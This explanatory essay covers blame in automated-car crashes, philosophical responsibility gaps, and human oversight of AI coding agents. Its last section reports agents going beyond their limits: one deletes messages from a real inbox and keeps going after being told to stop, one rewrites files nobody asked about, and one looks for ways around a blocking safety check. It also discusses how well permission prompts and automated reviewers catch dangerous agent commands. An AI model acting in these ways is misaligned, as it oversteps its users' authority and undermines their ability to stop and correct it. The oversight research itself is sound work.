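Elish had noticed that people began blaming Vasquez, the backup driver, almost at once. Within about a week of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Investigators had not yet published anything about the software.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. Sheila Polk (2019), that county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the rest of the case back. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

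The state charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

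The case only partly fits Elish's account. Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests, and some blame was fair, because she could have put the phone away and Uber's rules told her to. But Vasquez was the only person who faced a criminal charge, and other people had decided to suppress the braking, disable the Volvo's own system, remove the second driver and leave the recordings unwatched.

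The criminal law blamed Vasquez for the crash, but regulators and investigators focused on Uber and its technology. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, the company stopped all testing on public roads for nine months, and the NTSB's report is mostly about Uber.

### A driver and a carmaker share the blame

The driver in the Florida case was a customer, not an employee. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Miami with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to supervise it. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

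Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending, with its latest entry dated 9 July.

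The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it had no restriction on where Autopilot could be used, no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and no automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also blamed the way Tesla had described the system. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, likewise says that McGee thought he could attend to his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to believe that Autopilot would prevent a crash. It adds that Tesla misled the plaintiffs and the authorities to avoid handing over important crash data.

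In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for reversing the verdict. It says that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It argues that Florida law judges a product by what was known at the time, and that the three missing features were not standard. It adds that braking for roadside hazards could make a car stop for things that are not there and be hit from behind. The Chamber also says everyone knew that a Level 2 driver had to pay attention, and argues that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding others.

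Tesla's best argument is that the driver was pressing the accelerator while searching for his phone, and could easily have had the same crash in a car with no automation. To blame Tesla, the jury had to accept that if the company had designed or described Autopilot differently, he would have behaved differently or the car would have stopped him. People probably do take more risks with a phone when they trust the car to keep them safe, but it is hard to prove what this driver would have done.

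The argument about industry custom is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. In the same year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that six makers of Level 2 systems find better ways to detect when a driver had stopped paying attention. These features were uncommon in 2019, but they were known and practical, and the worry about false braking does not apply to them.

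The punitive damages are a separate dispute. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so the driver's greater responsibility does not rule them out. The size of the award is easier to challenge. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. The $200 million punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, but about one and a half times the full amount. If the court applied the cap to Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall to about $130 million.

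Verdicts like this one are rare because Tesla usually settles. In September 2026 it settled a case over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot drove into a fire engine at about 70 miles an hour, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to go ahead, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. Settlements compensate victims sooner, but the public seldom learns how a jury would have divided the blame.

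### Who was driving at the moment of impact?

Uber's automated system was technically off when its car hit Herzberg in Tempe. Vasquez had disengaged it by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg. A lawyer or an insurer will naturally ask whether the automation was on at the moment of a crash, but the fact that Vasquez had control at that moment explains almost nothing about why Herzberg died.

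Automation can also disengage by itself. When the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, stepped up its investigation of Autopilot in 2022, it reported on 16 crashes with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. A system that detects very late that it cannot handle a situation may well disengage just before a crash, so this finding does not show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off to escape blame, as some people concluded. The same investigation found that, where there was video, the drivers could have seen the hazard for an average of eight seconds. The time they had to react therefore depends on whether it is counted from when the hazard became visible or from when Autopilot disengaged.

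Crash statistics need a rule for crashes that happen soon after the automation disengages. Under an order that the regulator issued in 2021 and revised in 2025, companies must report a qualifying crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla's published safety figures count a crash against Autopilot if the system disengaged within five seconds of the impact. Both rules would include a crash in which Autopilot disengaged in the last second, but only the regulator's would include one in which the driver took the wheel ten seconds before impact and never got the car under proper control.

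A 30-second window is reasonable for reporting crashes, even though a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 900 metres in that time. Drivers in the Leeds simulator took more than 30 seconds to steady their steering, so a crash 20 seconds after a handover could still be a result of the handover. The window will also catch crashes that had nothing to do with automation, which is acceptable because a report only leads to an investigation. It would be a poor rule for deciding fault. The UK Act has a better test for that, which is whether the offence resulted from something the car did before the user took control.

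Sometimes the driver and the automation both act on the car at the same time. McGee's foot was on the accelerator while Autopilot was on. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. Such pedal data is powerful evidence for a manufacturer. It shows what the driver's foot did, but not whether he knew how the car would respond. The manufacturer usually holds the data too, which is why the accusation that Tesla withheld some of it in the Florida case is so serious.

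### How people divide blame in experiments

Real cases differ in too many ways to show whether people are biased against the human, but experiments can hold the crash constant and change only who was driving. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues had people read about a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

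In some stories only one driver made a mistake. For example, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver overrode it and steered into a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, and it made little difference whether that was a human or a machine. In other stories both drivers made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. In those cases, when a human and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the machine less.

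That second kind of story describes a missed takeover, as in Tempe. Awad and colleagues concluded from it that juries may be too lenient towards faulty automation if they set the standards for shared control, so regulators should set them instead.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues found that participants blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is the closest experimental match to Elish's claim, because the same people's judgements of blame and control did not match. It also suggests that people don't blame drivers simply because they don't realise how difficult it is to take over from a machine, so explaining the research on takeovers to a jury might not change its verdict very much.

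By contrast, Peng Liu and Yong Du found in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022) that people judged automation and its makers more harshly than human drivers. The results need not contradict each other, because people may be especially hard on a machine that causes a crash by itself and also think that a human who was supposed to be supervising it had the last chance to prevent the harm. The wording of the story probably matters too, since participants may blame "the car" less than they would blame the company that built it.

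Reading a short story about a crash also differs from sitting on a jury. The Florida jurors heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla had known and what it had told its customers. They gave the human the larger share of the blame, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but they were hardly lenient towards the automation. The verdict is a single case and may be overturned on appeal, but it suggests that the bias weakens when a named company made the machine and the victims' lawyers have months to examine that company's decisions.

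### Different institutions, different culprits

Elish's idea describes the criminal case in Arizona much better than the civil case in Florida. A criminal court usually has to identify a particular person who did a particular wrong thing, and a safety driver filmed looking at her phone easily fits that description. A company's crime is harder to describe when one team suppressed the braking, another changed the staffing and nobody watched the recordings. A civil court can divide responsibility into percentages, and victims have good reason to pursue the defendant that can pay. The French convictions of Airbus and Air France show that criminal law can reach companies too, although those convictions took 17 years.

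The Florida verdict does not fit the pattern of a person absorbing the blame for a machine. McGee bore the larger share of the responsibility, but he had been reckless and probably deserved most of it. Tesla bore by far the larger financial penalty. If the appeals court threw out the whole verdict because a reckless driver had caused the crash, the case would look more like Elish's examples, though it would still matter whether the court had relied on the driver's conduct or on a technical point of Florida law.

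Elish's account is most useful before a crash, when a company is deciding what its safety drivers or customers will have to do. Uber gave Vasquez a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped, and rarely checked how she was doing. That arrangement was not sensible, even though she was careless. An employer that assigns such a job can predict that someone will eventually fail at it, though not who, and that person will be the easiest to blame.

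## Is there a real responsibility gap, or only responsibility badly assigned?

Most apparent responsibility gaps are cases of badly assigned responsibility. When a handover goes wrong, someone has usually made an earlier choice for which they can fairly be held responsible, such as allowing too little time for the handover or switching the system on while half asleep. In a few crashes, however, everyone took reasonable care. Philosophers disagree about whether these are responsibility gaps or simply accidents, and the answer affects whether it is worth looking for someone to blame.

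### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea to describe machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. One example is a set of lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since it sold them. Better engineering would not have removed the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

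1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its maker cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The operator often cannot control it either, because it has better information than she has or works too fast for her to supervise.
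4. Nobody else has enough control.
5. Society will keep using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.
6. Therefore there will be more and more harms for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

This conclusion establishes a responsibility gap only if the harm also calls for someone to be responsible. Matthias also describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, which Matthias accepts as normal. However, Matthias thinks we must find someone responsible when, for example, a machine wrongly diagnoses cancer, because the mistake can cause great distress and expense, but blameless accidents can also cause both.

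A handover can raise the same problem without any learning, because the person lacks control for the same reason as the technician with the Mars vehicle: she cannot respond in time. Suppose again that the car hits and kills the road worker at second six of a ten-second transition period. The argument then becomes:

1. Nobody can sensibly blame the car.
2. The woman watching the film had no time to understand what was happening.
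3. The company behind the car could not have foreseen this event.
4. Nobody else was in a better position to prevent it.
5. The worker's death calls for someone to be to blame.
6. Therefore there is a responsibility gap.

Few people dispute that we cannot blame today's cars. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the usual reason, that blame and punishment are pointless if they cannot affect their target physically or mentally. The claims about the woman and the company are much easier to challenge. She had no time after the request, but she may have had plenty of time to act sensibly before it. The company may not have foreseen this combination of cones, lorry and worker, but it certainly knew about roadworks.

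A similar argument applies to AI agents even without time pressure. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) uses the term "proxy gap" for cases where a system acts for a user who does not understand how it produced its output and has little power to change it.

### Four kinds of gap

The discussion so far has been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there can also be gaps in other kinds of responsibility, and that large organisations produced such gaps long before machines could learn.

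A culpability gap arises when people cause an avoidable harm but each of them has a legitimate excuse. In the crash at second six, the law allowed the woman to look away, the carmaker relied on a supplier's software, the supplier trained it on data from thousands of other drivers, and an agency approved the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on having an excuse will take less care.

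A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. Suppose the woman took the wheel at second eight, and the worker's sister asks her why she swerved left. She can describe seeing the lorry, but she does not know why the car handed control back to her. She also does not know how much of the swerve was hers, because the car may still have been helping with the steering.

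Public bodies also have a duty to explain their decisions, and a public accountability gap arises when they cannot. An MP might ask why officials accepted a ten-second transition period for this car. If the reasons lie in confidential company data that the officials cannot interpret, the MP will not get a useful answer.

Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in it arises when people do not realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Uber had such a gap when it filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Users can have the same gap. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that people feel responsible during automated driving only while they keep perceiving the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, a car that drives well enough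 for its user to watch a film will also make her feel less responsible for it.

Da Silva objects that grouping these problems together can cause confusion, because solving the others would not fix the shortage of blame. A perfect explanation of why the car misread the cones would give the woman and the officials something to tell the family, but it would not make anyone culpable. This objection is correct, so the dispute about whether responsibility gaps exist is about culpability. But missing explanations and neglected duties are easier to fix than missing blame, and the worker's family may care about them just as much.

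### Is ordinary carelessness enough?

Deflationists think that morality and the law already have the concepts needed to assign responsibility in these cases. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Neither requires anyone to foresee the exact event. A caterer who leaves chicken in the sun cannot predict which guest will fall ill, but is still to blame when one does. Similarly, a company can know that some users will be too slow to take over without knowing which ones. Matthias dismissed this kind of statistical knowledge because it offers no guarantee against a particular error, but negligence does not require such a guarantee.

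On this view, the company is to blame for the worker's death if it was careless, and the death was an accident if it took every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise, compare such machines to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. Society can accept such accidents if it has reduced the overall risk and minimised the risk to each person. The second condition matters for handovers because a time budget that suits most users can still endanger slow users and anyone in front of them.

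Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap is supposed to exist when blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and there is no gap.

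The argument is valid, but it defeats only that definition. Da Silva instead defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel there should be and how much the leading theories can assign to anyone. This definition is consistent, since people can feel strongly that someone should be to blame when nobody is. It leaves open whether the feeling is justified.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that the impression of a responsibility gap often comes from a bad comparison. A human who drove into the worker at second six might well be to blame, so when the car does it, some blame can seem to be missing. But the car has no grasp of right and wrong, so a young child is a better comparison than an adult driver, and people don't think any blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

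The main objection to deflationism is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers and courts have for bridges. Simpson and Müller want the failure rate to be as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this would leave the standard to engineers, who might sincerely believe they had done all anyone could expect when the public would disagree. Courts no longer rely exclusively on doctors' opinions to decide what counts as medical negligence, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's interests.

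There is no agreed time budget for handovers and no UK minimum yet, so a court would struggle to decide whether giving a user eight seconds to take over was negligent. The solution is to set a standard. The deflationists are right that negligence is the appropriate concept, even though it cannot yet settle many cases.

### How far back can blame go?

Someone who could do nothing during a handover may still be to blame because of an earlier choice. Philosophers call this tracing, and their standard example is the drunk driver. He may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he chose to drive after drinking.

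Suppose the woman has gone a night without sleep. She switches the system on, nods off and sleeps through the transition demand. The car stops in a live lane and a van hits it. She had no control during the last ten seconds, but when she set off she knew she was exhausted and had to stay awake, and she could have rested instead. It is fair to trace the blame for the crash back to her choice to drive.

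Now suppose she was well rested but had not taken over from the car for six months, so she fumbled with the controls and was too late. Could we blame her for not practising? One of the main debates described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* is whether people are responsible only for consequences they foresaw. If they are, she is not to blame unless she realised that her skills might fade. If it is enough that she *should* have foreseen the consequences, the answer depends on what a sensible owner would know. An owner who ignored the manufacturer's advice to practise every month would be much easier to blame than one who was never given any.

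If we went back further and blamed her just for switching the system on, because everyone knows that handovers sometimes go wrong, we would have to blame every user for every failed handover, however well they behaved. That would create moral crumple zones and be unfair to people who had used the car exactly as the law allowed.

Tracing therefore seems fair only if the earlier choice was wrong, given what the person knew or should have known, and if the harm is the kind that made the choice wrong. Using the car while exhausted is wrong because the user may fall asleep. If the woman was exhausted but stayed awake, and the car hit the worker at second six because it had misread the cones, her exhaustion did not contribute to his death.

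Blame can also be traced to someone else. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a person who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash even though someone else is driving. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what happens, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. For example, an operator may have a good excuse because an enabler failed to install a safety device. In Tempe, blame can be traced to whoever decided to leave one person alone in the test car, as well as to Vasquez's decision to look away. Tracing also addresses the worry that companies could use machines to escape blame, because anyone who hands a task to a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

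Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think a manager is culpable for putting a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the developers, who usually have less say in the decision.

But if every earlier choice was reasonable, tracing a harm back to those choices leaves no one to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this and conclude that for some harms no one is to blame.

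### Too many people to answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible. Responsibility here means answerability, or owing others an account of one's conduct. Kiener proposes that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. This answerability is "strict" because she need not have done anything wrong.

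The main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver cannot undo the death, so the next best thing includes explaining himself and acknowledging his part in it.

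Many people can meet these conditions when an automated car crashes. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has designed software that sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan has fitted his car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it, and adding more people does not make any of them less answerable. A jury's percentages, as in the Florida Tesla case, also have to divide up the damages, which is a separate question from who is answerable.

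Laypeople may think about responsibility in a similar way. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence from Noh that they spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved.

This abundance makes it impractical to make everyone answer, but it is arbitrary and unfair to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that someone can avoid the unfairness by volunteering to answer. The UK's authorised self-driving entity volunteers in a similar way before any crash, but it answers to a regulator. On Kiener's view, the people who were harmed are entitled to an answer, so the worker's family might still not get the one they are owed.

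One objection is that Kiener has changed the subject, because someone can be answerable without being to blame. The response is to ask why anyone would still *need* blame once there was a fair system for making people answer. If the answers revealed that someone was at fault, blame could follow. This is a good response when nobody was at fault, since an honest account may be all a victim's family can fairly ask for. It is less convincing otherwise. The families of those who died on Air France 447 had a detailed official report by 2012 and still spent years seeking a guilty verdict.

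Strict answerability is also hard to apply to a missed takeover. The woman who keeps watching her film has failed to act, and Kiener sets aside the question of responsibility for omissions. Switching the system on may still count as a contribution. Kiener also assumes that users must stay alert enough to take control whenever necessary, while the UK user is allowed to ignore the road until the car issues a demand. At second six she may therefore owe the family very little, although most people would think badly of her if she left without a word.

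### From blame to control

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two more precise ones: epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, which are faults in how control is distributed.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain a closely related idea, the control gap, which exists when a person or machine has less control than it should have and therefore exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If the sun dazzles a careful, sober driver and she crashes, she has no control gap, because the risk she posed was acceptable. Machines are not moral agents, so the duty to close their control gaps falls on the people who design, build and regulate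 them.

The Uber car had a control gap of this kind when its software suppressed hard braking for one second without alerting the person who was supposed to act. Anyone reviewing the design could have found this fault before the crash without deciding whom to blame.

Because they focus on control, Veluwenkamp's concepts are more useful for designing handovers than the older concept of a responsibility gap. They are less useful to a bereaved family, because a regulator could correct every misalignment of control in a car without telling the family whether anyone had done wrong.

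### Nobody, somebody unknown, or the wrong person

When people complain that nobody has answered for a crash, they may mean that nobody is responsible, that someone is responsible but nobody can work out who, or that the wrong person is being blamed. Handovers can cause all three problems, and each needs a different remedy.

A person can be responsible even when nobody can identify them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The chapter describes a related problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized near the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to tell how much each had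 contributed. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry to illustrate a responsibility gap, because no individual seemed seriously enough at fault for a disaster of that size. The two readings differ over whether many small faults can add up to a large one.

Handovers create uncertainty about who is responsible when nobody can tell whether the person or the machine had control, or when many teams have shaped the system. The remedy is better information, such as timestamped records of who had control and a list of who approved each design decision, along with investigators who have the power to see both.

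Handovers probably make it easiest to blame the wrong person, or to blame one person for too much. The human at the controls is visible and was often the last who could have acted. Vasquez was careless, but she was blamed too much for a crash she did not cause alone. The same could happen to the UK user at second twelve if she was responding but too slowly. Better records would not protect her, because they would show that her time had run out. She needs a different rule, such as a longer transition period or a defence for users who respond promptly.

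Cases where nobody is really to blame are probably rare. The crash at second six is one if the company took all reasonable care. More investigation would not reveal a culprit, and convicting someone anyway would be unjust. The family needs compensation, an honest explanation and some assurance that other cars will not repeat the mistake. The UK scheme largely provides for the compensation and the assurance, but not the explanation.

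When nobody is responsible for a death, someone may still be responsible for that gap. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) studies this with a mathematical model of people making decisions in sequence. In one example, a legislature is responsible for a gap because it could have prevented it. Such gaps often arise because managers assigned tasks badly, or because their leaders never gave them the means to assign tasks well. In the model, tracing responsibility back far enough always leads to someone. For the crash at second six, it leads to Parliament, which could have made someone criminally liable for how the car drove but decided not to. Parliament had good reasons, but MPs should be prepared to explain them to the worker's family.

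## How does control pass between people and AI agents, and do people catch the errors?

People who supervise AI agents miss many of the agents' errors, even when the agent stops and waits for an answer. In experiments, most people approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among routine ones, and programmers fixed fewer than half of the hidden faults in an agent's code. The programmers were usually confident about the faulty code they accepted. Software companies have responded by giving much of the checking to other AI systems. These systems catch more dangerous commands than people do, but people probably know less about what their agents are doing as a result.

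### One coding task, five handovers

A developer at a subscription company learns that its billing software has charged some customers twice after a refund, and she tells a coding agent to find and fix the fault. This delegation is the first handover. The developer knows how refunds should work and that the finance team still relies on a database table that looks abandoned. The agent has only her two-sentence instruction and the code. Facts that are obvious to someone who has worked on a system for years may not appear anywhere in its files. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, who found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed.

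Twenty minutes later the agent asks permission to run a script. It has read dozens of files by now, and the developer has read none of them. She knows what the script could damage, but only the agent has its contents. She learns little from the permission prompt, because it usually shows a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is inside.

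Next, the agent asks the developer whether the old code is meant to treat a same-day cancellation as a refund. This handover suits people well because the developer knows the answer and the question directs her to the one thing she has to decide.

Then the agent gets stuck because the tests need a password it does not have and an automatic safety check blocks its attempts to find another way in. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, stops and turns to the person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The developer has been in a meeting for an hour. She can see that the agent is stuck but not what it has tried, and reading its record of the attempts would take a long time. Of the five handovers, this escalation is the most like a car's takeover request.

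The user supplies the password, and a little later she notices the agent rewriting the invoice templates, which she never mentioned. She interrupts it but doesn't know what else it has changed. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent halfway through worked badly, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again. An interruption can also fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

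### How supervision changes with experience

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic researchers analysed millions of interactions from the company's own customers. They measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

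Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead.

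That is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. A turn without permission prompts can run longer, which gives the user more time to interrupt it, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In a large sample of interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The counts also do not measure how often people should have stepped in.

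The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are useful because they work even when nobody is watching. They don't protect against silent failures, in which the agent goes wrong without showing any uncertainty. Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. It also relied on Claude to classify the interactions, so the finer percentages deserve some caution.

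Supervision has loosened since February. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which required a person to approve most actions.

### The swapped permission prompt

The new default, "auto mode", replaces most permission prompts with a second AI model that compares risky actions with what the user asked for and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic published an experiment to justify the change when it announced it.

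Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the evaluation was about the prompts.

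Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused just 6 that it allowed. The commands that both stopped, and those that neither stopped, follow from these figures:

stopped by both = 143 − 6 = 137

stopped by neither = 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110

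The automatic reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. They caught nearly 15 per cent of the commands the reviewer blocked, so those it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Having a person check commands after an automatic reviewer may therefore add less protection than one would hope. These testers saw the dangerous command among many harmless ones, and someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better.

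Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start.

The design probably made people look worse than they would at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and some reason to finish the job, although people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The exact figure of 13.6 per cent is a poor guide to how well a developer would guard her own company's customer records, but people in a realistic setting would have to do far better to reach 89 per cent.

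Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. It did measure false alarms for an earlier version of the reviewer, which blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and let through 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted. With 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

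When dangerous actions are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At those rates the reviewer would stop about 8 of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so more than four in five of its blocks would be mistakes. A person who got such alarms would soon learn to ignore them, but an agent can usually try another route, so each mistaken block does little harm. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer at the rival coding company Cursor. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of conversations.

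The earlier version's misses are more worrying than its false alarms. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. For example, a request to tidy up proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

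Anthropic chose the test and has an interest in the results. It sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

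Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode had stopped every attack hidden in the material agents read. His caution seems right. The finding that people approve too readily is safer to accept, because other researchers have found signs of this too.

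### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that rate alone is little evidence of it, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes, so they evidently still disagree with it when they have something worth reading.

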